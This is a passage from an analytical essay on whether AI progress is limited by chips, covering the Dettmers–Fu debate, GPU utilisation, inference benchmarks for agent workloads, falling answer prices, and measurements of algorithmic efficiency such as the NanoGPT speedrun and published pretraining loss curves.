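There is little evidence on how fast chips improve without new features. Epoch AI's older trend of 33% a year, for GPUs released up to 2021, leaves out Tensor Cores and short number formats, as its researchers later noted in a comment on *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Neither feature can therefore explain that trend, but a single trend fitted over 15 years is weak evidence about the last three.

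HBM should not be listed as a one-off feature, because it has improved with nearly every generation. Dettmers partly concedes this later in the essay. He allows for faster HBM and for packaging that makes chips cheaper to manufacture, but expects no other gains.

Rubin is a better test of the argument. Nvidia launched it a month after the essay appeared, and its 3.5-fold speedup over the GB200 did not come from a shorter number format. The gain per dollar is smaller, and for whole racks it nearly disappears if the highest price estimates are right. Dettmers was wrong about speed, but whether he was also wrong about cost depends on prices that Nvidia has not published.

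### How many years of scaling are left?

Dettmers concludes that scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, which would end it between December 2026 and December 2027. He argues that the computation required by the scaling laws grows exponentially, but GPUs used to improve exponentially too, so costs rose only roughly linearly. Now that GPUs have stopped improving, he says, costs must rise exponentially, which will soon become physically impossible. He also expects improvements in the design of whole racks, such as faster ways to move a model's stored conversations between chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

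The claim about past costs is the weak point. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the growth of training compute at about 4× a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much speed each year, developers had to make up the remaining factor of about 2.7 to 2.9 with more spending, longer training runs or better use of their chips. Hennessy's slides also show demand for computation growing about twice as fast as GPU performance, with more chips, power and money making up the difference. Costs were therefore already rising exponentially while scaling worked. A slowdown in chips would make them rise faster, but when scaling ends depends on when developers run out of money, electricity or factories.

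Other forecasters put that date later. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute*, 2026) that the main constraints were chip manufacturing, memory and factories. He expects the limit by 2030 to be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML makes. That might cap growth at about 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis expected data-centre capacity to grow by 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. These forecasts come from a firm that sells research to the industry, but construction showed no sign of stopping a year after the essay. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in February 2026, two months after Dettmers called the scaling gains of 2025 unimpressive.

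### Fu's reply

Dan Fu accepts that computation has physical limits but thinks developers are far from reaching them. According to Together AI's summary of his figures, recent training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that better software, designed together with the hardware, could provide the next tenfold gain.

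The 20% comes from Meta's figures for Llama 4 Behemoth. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta as saying it trained the model in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, at 390 trillion operations a second per GPU. That is 19.7% of an H100's FP8 peak. Nesov estimates the whole run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 46 days at that speed, or 18 days at 50% of peak.

But the same 390 trillion is 39% of the H100's FP16 peak. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives 35% to 50% as typical of well-optimised work and 10% to 20% as typical of poorly optimised work, so Meta's engineers may have done a normal job but got little out of FP8. Going from 20% to 50% of the FP8 peak would make training 2.5 times as fast. Training in FP4, which Fu also proposes, could double that to 5 times, but H100s have no FP4 circuits. A tenfold gain would therefore need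 newer chips as well as better software.

Fu also argues that today's models lag behind current hardware because developers trained them on old chips. The available figures support this. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the world had 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025, together about 40% of all AI computing capacity. A run on 100,000 GB300s, at Meta's 20% utilization and still in FP8, would have about 7 times Behemoth's computing power. In FP4, it would have about 24 times as much as Behemoth.

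New chips also take time to become useful. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported that GB200 racks were still unreliable in August 2025, well after sales began. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, writes that a developer cannot offer a much larger flagship model to all its users until there are enough of the new racks to serve it. A GB200 rack has nearly 14 terabytes of HBM, compared with 0.64 terabytes in a server with eight H100s, so developers have reason to keep models at a size that suits the older servers until the new racks are plentiful.

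The low figures for inference are harder to interpret, because the memory problem that Dettmers describes causes some of them. An H100 serving one user with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights reaches about 0.3% of its peak speed, because it spends nearly all its time reading weights. Serving 64 users in each pass raises this to 21%. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would take about 300 users, and each user's conversation takes up additional memory and bandwidth. Software can recover some of this idle capacity, but not all of it.

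Software for new models often runs very poorly at first. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that inference performance improved 100-fold in 26 days. The gain was that large because the first day's software was so bad, and software that engineers have tuned for a year has much less room to improve.

### Where Dettmers and Fu disagree

The two met on 22 January 2026 for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), hosted by Matt Turck. They agreed on more than their essay titles suggest. Both thought AI's impact would depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it, and both urged listeners to use AI agents. Fu said agents could already help with GPU kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that run on the chip, which he called the "final boss" of programming.

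Part of their dispute is about what AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, which better chips would not settle. Dettmers requires it to do everything humans can, including physical work, so a system that writes excellent GPU kernels would not count. He expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. Fu cares more about whether AI does useful work, and the case for AGI is much easier to make by that standard.

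Dettmers and Fu also mean different things by better hardware. Dettmers means what a new GPU offers per dollar, and Fu means how much work people can get out of GPUs in total. Fu could be right that software can still improve a lot even if GPUs stopped improving.

The factual disagreement between Dettmers and Fu is about how much capacity software can recover. Dettmers wrote that efficient large-scale inference is "largely a solved engineering problem", close to the physical optimum. That is hard to reconcile with Fu's single-digit utilisation figure unless memory explains nearly all of the gap. Engineers could settle this by comparing the speed of well-tuned software with the limit set by memory bandwidth. Dettmers's own lab has since produced a small piece of evidence for Fu's side. Dettmers says the kernels behind the 450 tokens a second on a Mac came from an AI agent that he and his students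 left to optimise them without feedback. However, Macs are different hardware from data-centre GPUs, and engineers have spent far less effort optimising software for Macs.

### An older forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from about 2022, forecast that GPUs built on today's type of transistor would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations a second.

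"Predicting GPU Performance" used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. It then extended both trends until each reached a limit. For transistors, the limit was 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. When the barrier inside a transistor is only a few atoms thick, electrons leak through it even when the transistor is off. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. The model was run 1,000 times with different guesses for the two limits. The median run reached the transistor limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033, and speed stayed flat from then on.

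This differs from Dally's account, which credits transistors with a factor of only 2.5 in a 1,000-fold gain, because the two measure different things. Epoch AI measured FP32 speed without Tensor Cores, which excludes gains from shorter numbers, matrix instructions and skipped zeros. A plateau in that measure would leave room for the kinds of gains that produced most of Huang's law.

It is too early to judge the forecast, because its window opens in 2027. By the forecast's own measure, the H100 does 67 trillion operations a second, just below the range predicted for the ceiling. With Tensor Cores it does 495 trillion, and Rubin does about four times that, already above the top of the range. The researchers also assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years and left out three-dimensional chips, though AMD has stacked its computing dies on top of other dies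 since 2023.

TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, plans to start production of its "1.4-nanometre" process in 2028. If process names kept halving about every four years, as they did between 28 and 5 nanometres, they would reach 0.7 nanometres around 2032, two years after Epoch AI's median date. The names are a poor guide to physical size, but Epoch AI also used them, after finding that they closely tracked the smallest dimension of the transistor.

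Nvidia's plans already rely heavily on adding silicon. In the roadmap it showed in March 2025, Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, had four dies and a peak of 100,000 trillion FP4 operations a second. Rubin has two dies and a peak of 50,000 trillion, so the two chips would have the same peak speed per die.

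## How much faster do chips get on real AI work?

The GB300, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip of 2025, does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 of 2022. It trains a large model about four times as fast, and by Epoch AI's estimate it can serve about 25 times as many requests from AI agents. The figures differ because each kind of work is limited by a different aspect of the chip's performance.

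### Why extra FLOP/s can go to waste

To write each token for a single user, an H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights spends about 21 milliseconds reading the weights and almost no time on arithmetic. With 64 users in the same pass, it still reads the weights only once but does 64 times the arithmetic, which takes about 4.5 milliseconds. The chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches the next ones, so a pass lasts about as long as the slower of the two jobs:

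time per pass ≈ the larger of (bytes to read / bandwidth) and (operations / peak speed).

| Chip serving 64 users | Reading | Arithmetic | Time per pass | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 21 ms | 4.5 ms | 21 ms | about 3,000 |
| H100 with twice the FLOP/s | 21 ms | 2.3 ms | 21 ms | about 3,000 |
| H100 with twice the bandwidth | 10.5 ms | 4.5 ms | 10.5 ms | about 6,000 |

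Doubling the FLOP/s alone gains nothing here. Even if reading and arithmetic could not overlap at all, the gain would be only about 10%.

When processing the user's prompt, though, the chip has all the tokens from the start and can put them through the model together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 71 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only 21 milliseconds of reading from memory, so a chip with twice the FLOP/s finishes in half the time. Training is similar, because the training text is also there from the start.

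The chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation, so it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, called the KV cache, shares the chip's memory with the weights and becomes very large in long conversations. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several kinds of chip. Half of the requests to the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had more than 88,000 tokens of input, while the median output was 413 tokens. Nearly all of the input was text that the system had processed earlier in the session.

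Extra memory can therefore help more than in proportion to its size. An eight-GPU server has about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory with Nvidia's B200 (Blackwell) and 2.3 terabytes, or 50% more, with the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits each. This leaves about 0.7 terabytes for conversations on the B200 server and 1.5 on the B300 server, about twice as much. In line with this estimate, the B200 server had room for about 22 million cached tokens in the tests, and the B300 server had room for 43 million. While running 384 agent sessions at once, the B300 server found 91% of the tokens it needed in fast memory. The B200 server, with only 196 sessions, found 73% there and fetched most of the rest from slower memory.

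The extra memory also costs money. Quilici and colleagues found that the two chips performed similarly on this model per dollar of total cost, which includes power and hosting.

A system's speed depends on how many users share each pass through the model. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a Rubin NVL72 system, tested in November, produced about 800 tokens a second in total with five requests at once, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests it produced almost 49,000, but each user got only 32, and a tenth of them waited more than nine seconds for the first token. Both results come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI speed tests. A vendor that quotes only the larger total leaves out the slow responses, which would make a chatbot unpleasant for most people to use.

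### Models too big for one chip

Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and Quilici and colleagues found that the model does not fit on one B200 server. Operators must split such a model across many chips, which exchange data for every token.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. On a server with eight GPUs, each GPU holds many experts and each expert gets few tokens per pass, so the GPU reads a lot of weights to do little arithmetic. If 72 GPUs share the experts, each GPU holds fewer of them, and every expert works on tokens from many more users. But tokens then have to travel between GPUs at every layer, so this only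 helps if the links are fast.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs with high-speed links. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis's measurements of the B200 running DeepSeek R1, which produced 941 tokens a second per GPU in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack, 4.4 times as many. The silicon was the same, so part of the speed Nvidia advertised for Blackwell came from the wiring between the chips.

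In the AgentX tests, however, the eight-GPU servers gave more output per dollar than the racks on MiniMax M3, a smaller model with 432 billion weights. This was partly because the program that assigns requests to GPUs could not always keep up, and nobody had yet tuned the code for spreading this model across many GPUs.

The best chip also depends on the task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, reports that the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic varies substantially between model designs and between uses, such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer.

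### Epoch AI's index for agent work

In November 2026 Li published Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which replaces FLOP/s with an estimate of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, the calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result, expressed in units of one GB300, depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, and its support for short number formats.

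The table scales the published ratios so that the H100 equals 1. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 is about 25 times as fast as the H100, 8 times as fast as the H200, and 1.9 times as fast as a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Rubin is about 2.2 times as fast as the GB300.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | Estimated agent capacity per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | about 3 |
| B300, eight-GPU server | about 2.5 | about 13 |
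| GB300, 72-GPU rack | about 2.5 | about 25 |
| Rubin, 72-GPU rack | 8.8 | about 55 |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100. Its threefold advantage comes entirely from larger and faster memory.

For Rubin, by contrast, peak speed overstates the gain. Its 8-bit speed is more than three times the GB300's, but its estimated agent capacity rises only about as much as its memory bandwidth, which is 2.4 times as high. At the earlier price estimates of $60,000 to $70,000 for a Rubin GPU and $42,000 for a GB300, Rubin would serve about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many agents per dollar of chip. That is arguably a modest gain for a buyer who runs agents, although Rubin came out only a year after the GB300.

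The index calculates what the hardware could do with good enough software. When Epoch AI compared it with real results for Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the modelled output. Even so, other measurements suggest that the gap between Hopper and Blackwell Ultra is very large. In the AgentX tests with the Qwen3.5 model, a B300 running in FP4 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Adjusting the index for the difference in chip price would give about 8 times.

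Nvidia reports that GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is a larger gain than Epoch AI's eightfold per chip, which would be only about fourfold per watt because a GB300 draws about twice the power of an H200. Nvidia's benchmark counts only agents served at a set speed. An old chip that barely reaches that speed can serve very few agents, so the choice of speed can inflate the ratio.

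### Why capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold

Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li estimates that their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of peak speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

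Most of that improvement comes from changes in which chips people own. By mid-2026, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra provided about 73% of agent capacity but only half of the peak speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU provided about 14% of agent capacity.

Epoch AI expects growth in total agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year before. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will gradually fall towards 3.3-fold a year. The next chip generation also brings a smaller gain on this measure, 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

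The 4.6 figure counts against the view that chips limit AI, because it implies that hardware for the fastest-growing use of AI improved much faster than the specifications suggest. But it reflects both better chips and many more of them, and a good part of the gain from better chips will not recur.

### Training follows the specification sheet more closely

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from MLCommons, measures how long a whole system takes to train a given model to a given quality. MLCommons (2025) describes the tests as open-source and peer-reviewed. In the 2025 rounds, by Nvidia's count, Blackwell GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, about 2.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. Blackwell Ultra was more than four times as fast as Hopper. Peak speed, weighted by the number of bits, rose 2.5-fold for Blackwell (GB200) and 3.8-fold for Blackwell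 Ultra (GB300). The training gains are close to these increases, as expected for work that keeps the arithmetic units busy.

Much of the gain relies on FP4. Nvidia says FP4 runs at twice the rate of FP8 on Blackwell and three times the rate on Blackwell Ultra. It also says low-precision training takes careful design to stay accurate. In late 2025 no other company had submitted an FP4 result that met the benchmark's accuracy requirements.

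MLPerf's record times also reflect both better chips and more chips. In late 2025 Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes on more than 5,000 Blackwell GPUs. The best earlier Blackwell run took about 27 minutes on about 2,500 GPUs, so training was 2.7 times faster, but each GPU did only about 1.3 times as much work per minute.

Until 2025, MLCommons's largest training test used a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, which Nvidia trained in 3.4 minutes on about 11,600 H100s in 2024. After MLCommons switched to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the best Blackwell run of the first round took 27 minutes on about 2,500 GPUs. Genkina's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* describes the new test as the latest and most demanding. Based on GPU counts and run times, and allowing for Blackwell being 2.2 times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation, the new test needed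 nearly four times as much work. That increase was larger than the speedup from one chip generation. Record times also jumped at earlier changes of test model, after falling for a while. MLCommons picks models that resemble what its members train, so the pattern supports the view that developers' ambitions grow faster than chips improve, but it doesn't show that chips are improving slowly.

Developers make up the difference by using more chips, and each chip does nearly as much work in a large cluster as in a small one. In the November 2026 round, Google reported 96% efficiency when it scaled pretraining up to 4,096 TPUs. Its biggest run, on 8,192 TPUs, finished in 1.7 minutes.

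Better software also speeds up training on the same hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the same round, Nvidia's training results on unchanged hardware improved by 20% to 85%, depending on the model, and AMD's by about 20%. It attributes part of the progress to coding agents that now monitor and adjust the low-level programs. Rubin first appeared in that round, in systems of up to 1,024 GPUs, while the largest GB300 system had 10,240.

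### The same chip a few months later

The speed a customer gets from a chip changes over time, while its specifications stay the same. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes new hardware as a yearly jump and software as a continuous improvement on top. SemiAnalysis built its benchmark, now called InferenceX, to track these changes. Its engineers originally ran the tests every night. According to *About InferenceX*, they now rerun a test whenever its configuration changes, for example with a new software release, and publish the full logs so that anyone can repeat it.

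The largest before-and-after figure is for AMD's MI355X, which served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and at 3,660 by May, according to Wing, an investment firm. Three changes to an open-source program produced the 19-fold gain. The chip had been running far below its capacity in February, so most of the gain was AMD recovering speed that its customers had already paid for. The same is true of the hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 in 26 days.

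Software can change which chip is the better buy. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 with one common setup. Then engineers at Nvidia and Inferact, a company that works on the open-source program vLLM, improved the code, and the B200 pulled ahead.

Engineers can also get more from a server by avoiding repeated calculations. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight B300s running 512 agent sessions for eight hours. With fast memory alone, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier calculations. Adding a shared store of old conversations on ordinary solid-state drives increased output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7 and raised the share of requests that started receiving an answer within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, and the test was chosen to show its value,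 but the mechanism is sound because reusing a stored result takes less computation than recalculating it.

Software gains make it harder to say how much better a new chip is. Quilici and colleagues report that Hopper chips run Kimi K3 poorly, partly because engineers have not written well-tuned programs for that combination. A fair comparison would give both generations equally good software, but engineers usually focus on the newest one. Some of Blackwell's lead over the H100 therefore exists because engineers have done less to tune software for the H100. At launch, however, immature software makes a new chip look slower than it could be.

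### What makes AI answers cheaper?

Users see all these improvements as lower prices. *The Price of Progress* measures how quickly the price of an answer of a given quality falls. The researchers, led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, combined test scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software).

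The price of running a test is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. This matters because newer models often charge less per token but write many more tokens before they answer. The researchers then fitted

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(performance) + β₂ × time,

where performance is the test score on a scale that allows for its upper limit. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls when the score stays fixed.

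For models on the price frontier, where no earlier model was both better and cheaper, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, prices fell a little over half as fast. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 a year, and slowest for the lowest scores, by a factor of 1.7 a year. The evidence on SWE-bench Verified is thin, with 21 prices for 19 models.

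Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026 is higher. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the cost of answering a GPQA-Diamond question, with a model that gets at least 81.25% right, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The two studies cover different years and a different range of scores, and some of the gap is expected because costs fall faster at the highest scores.

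To separate the causes, the MIT team first looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The team divided the price decline for these models by the improvement in chip price-performance. That left a decline of about 3× a year, which the team attributed to better algorithms in a broad sense. It attributed the difference in price declines between closed and open models to shrinking profit margins.

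| Cause | Rough size, per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by specification | 1.3× to 1.5× | Prices of new chips and memory |
| Systems software and smaller or better models, together | about 3× | Peak speed and bandwidth for software; no known limit for models |
| Profit margins and competition | about 1.1× to 2.6×, if the rest of a 5× to 10× fall belongs here | Providers can't sell below cost for long |

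The last row is what remains after dividing by the other rows, so it also contains their errors. Cuts to margins can explain a sudden drop in price but not a long decline. A provider that keeps 70% of its price as margin can cut the price to 30% of its old level once, and then it has no margin left. The study's clearest sign of competition is a sudden fall in the price of closed models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA-Diamond, with no matching fall for open models.

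The 3× probably overstates software progress. The researchers divided by a general trend in chip price-performance, but inference on new chips has improved much faster than that. By Epoch AI's index, a dollar spent on GB300s buys about 15 times as much agent capacity as a dollar spent on H100s, or roughly 2.5 times as much each year over three years. Based on chip specifications, the gain was 2.33-fold, or about 1.3 times a year. Better memory and faster links between chips could therefore account for some of the apparent algorithmic progress. The correction is likely to be much smaller than the gap between those two rates suggests, because short exam questions strain memory far less than agents with 262,000 tokens of context do, and many operators were still using Hopper for much of the period.

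Nobody has cleanly separated the gains due to systems software from those due to smaller models. Both reduce what an answer costs to produce, but a smaller model does so on any chip. If a new model with a quarter of the weights scores as well as the old one, the chip reads a quarter as much data for each token and can generate tokens about four times as fast. Getting the same quality from less computation depends on better algorithms, and those gains are separate from what a chip's owner can recover by tuning.

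Despite falling prices, the cost of running the frontier models of the day on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers built larger models that reason at greater length. At a fixed cost per test, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast.

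## How fast do better algorithms reduce the computation that AI needs?

Epoch AI's usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given standard by a factor of about three each year. The data are consistent with factors from 1.8 to 5.3, and the estimate covers only pretraining. Chips have improved much more slowly, gaining about 49% a year in speed per dollar since 2023.

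### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers choose a level of performance, usually a certain loss on a certain text, and work out how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach it:

efficiency gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method.

If last year's recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the chosen loss and this year's needs 4 × 10²³, the gain is 2.5-fold. Two models rarely have exactly the same loss, so researchers usually fit scaling curves and read the compute from them.

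Scaling curves are so flat that small differences in loss turn into large differences in compute. Under the scaling law with the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a new method that leaves 10% less loss above the floor does as well as the old method with 8.2 times the compute. If the true difference is 9%, the gain is 6.6-fold, and if it is 11%, the gain is 10.3-fold. For this reason alone, estimates of algorithmic progress are bound to be rough.

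The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It uses more than 200 test results, published between 2012 and 2023, on two standard collections of text. The compute a model needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI, where Ho works, rounds the gain to threefold.

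If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain in 2023 and algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match it with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. At the slow end of the interval, matching it in 2026 would take 25 times as much compute as at the fast end.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate implies that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute on every model, small or large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach's group at MIT, tested that assumption. The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed the main innovations of those years from small models, one at a time, to measure how much each had helped. Even with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

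Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The two differ little on small models, but the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares algorithmic progress to dark energy, the unseen force thought to drive the expansion of the universe, because the influence of both grows with scale.

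The effect follows from the scaling law. Suppose, with invented exponents, that an LSTM's loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.05) and a transformer's as C^(−0.06), and that they do equally well at some small amount of compute. Counting compute in multiples of that amount, an LSTM needs C^1.2 to match a transformer that uses C, so the efficiency gain is

C^1.2 / C = C^0.2.

The transformer is 4 times as efficient with a thousand times the starting compute, and 16 times as efficient with a million times. A university group with a few GPUs and a company with a hundred thousand would therefore measure different rates of progress from the same inventions. The threefold figure may be about right for frontier developers and much too high for everyone else.

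### Better data counted as better algorithms

Models from different years usually learned from different text, so an estimate that compares them credits algorithms with gains from cleaner data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data. They trained models with different combinations of the public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Models that learned from different text can't be compared by loss, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

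At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data alone accounts for about 1.5-fold a year and model recipes for about 1.2-fold.

These were tiny models. One H100 could do 10¹⁹ operations in about seven hours at the speed Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth. Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split holds at the frontier. First, a small model can store little, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model has room for mediocre text. Second, much research on model design was meant to keep training stable on more chips, with more weights and longer texts, rather than to save compute. A seven-hour run on one chip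 cannot show the value of that research.

Data gains may also be harder to repeat. In 2019 a typical public collection held about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and developers trained separate programs to predict which pages would help a model most. There is a limit to how much they can gain by filtering the same pages. Text written by AI models could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test whether it works. It also makes compute harder to count, because a small model trained on a large model's output benefits from compute that nobody adds to the small model's total.

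### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, and training ends when its loss on a public collection of web text reaches 3.28. Because everyone uses the same hardware, every gain comes from software.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied 77 training-speed records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Chips that gain 49% a year in speed per dollar would take more than eight years to improve that much.

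A METR researcher read the code changes behind the records with the help of Claude Code and sorted them by how original each idea was and by where it came from.

| Sorted by | Kind of record | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Shallow or moderate | about 21× | Upgrading a standard software library |
| Originality | Deep or breakthrough | about 1.5× (the remainder) | Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights |
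| Origin | Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | Flash Attention 3, faster code for a core step of transformers |
| Origin | Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | A connection pattern from image models |
| Origin | Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× | Hashing pairs of tokens into extra inputs for each layer |

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but new inventions gave only 1.6-fold over the whole period, or about 30% a year. The contest began with plain code, and most of the first 20 records brought it up to date with published research. Progress has slowed as the contestants have run out of published methods to copy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* put the speedup at 33-fold after 82 records, in July 2026. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

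Part of the speedup comes from systems software, not algorithmic efficiency. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach each compared the speedrun with the original 2019 training of GPT-2, and METR reports that both found that the FLOP needed for a run fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. In total, Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, which includes gains such as 16-bit arithmetic and faster attention code, while Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold.

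Small-scale studies therefore find gains of less than twofold a year, well below Epoch AI's threefold, which is consistent with the largest gains appearing only at scale. The speedrun is still useful to frontier developers when an idea carries over to large models. Muon, for example, came from the speedrun's third record and was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. METR warns that other tricks from the contest may help only tiny models.

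### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders know much less about the largest models because developers seldom publish their compute, data or loss. OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic released its own in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists many of the loss values.

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
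|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
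| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's values are lower because it measures loss on different data and in different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

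Cotra and Denain's measurements for METR show that OpenAI's curve fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Their fit leaves out the unreleased model.

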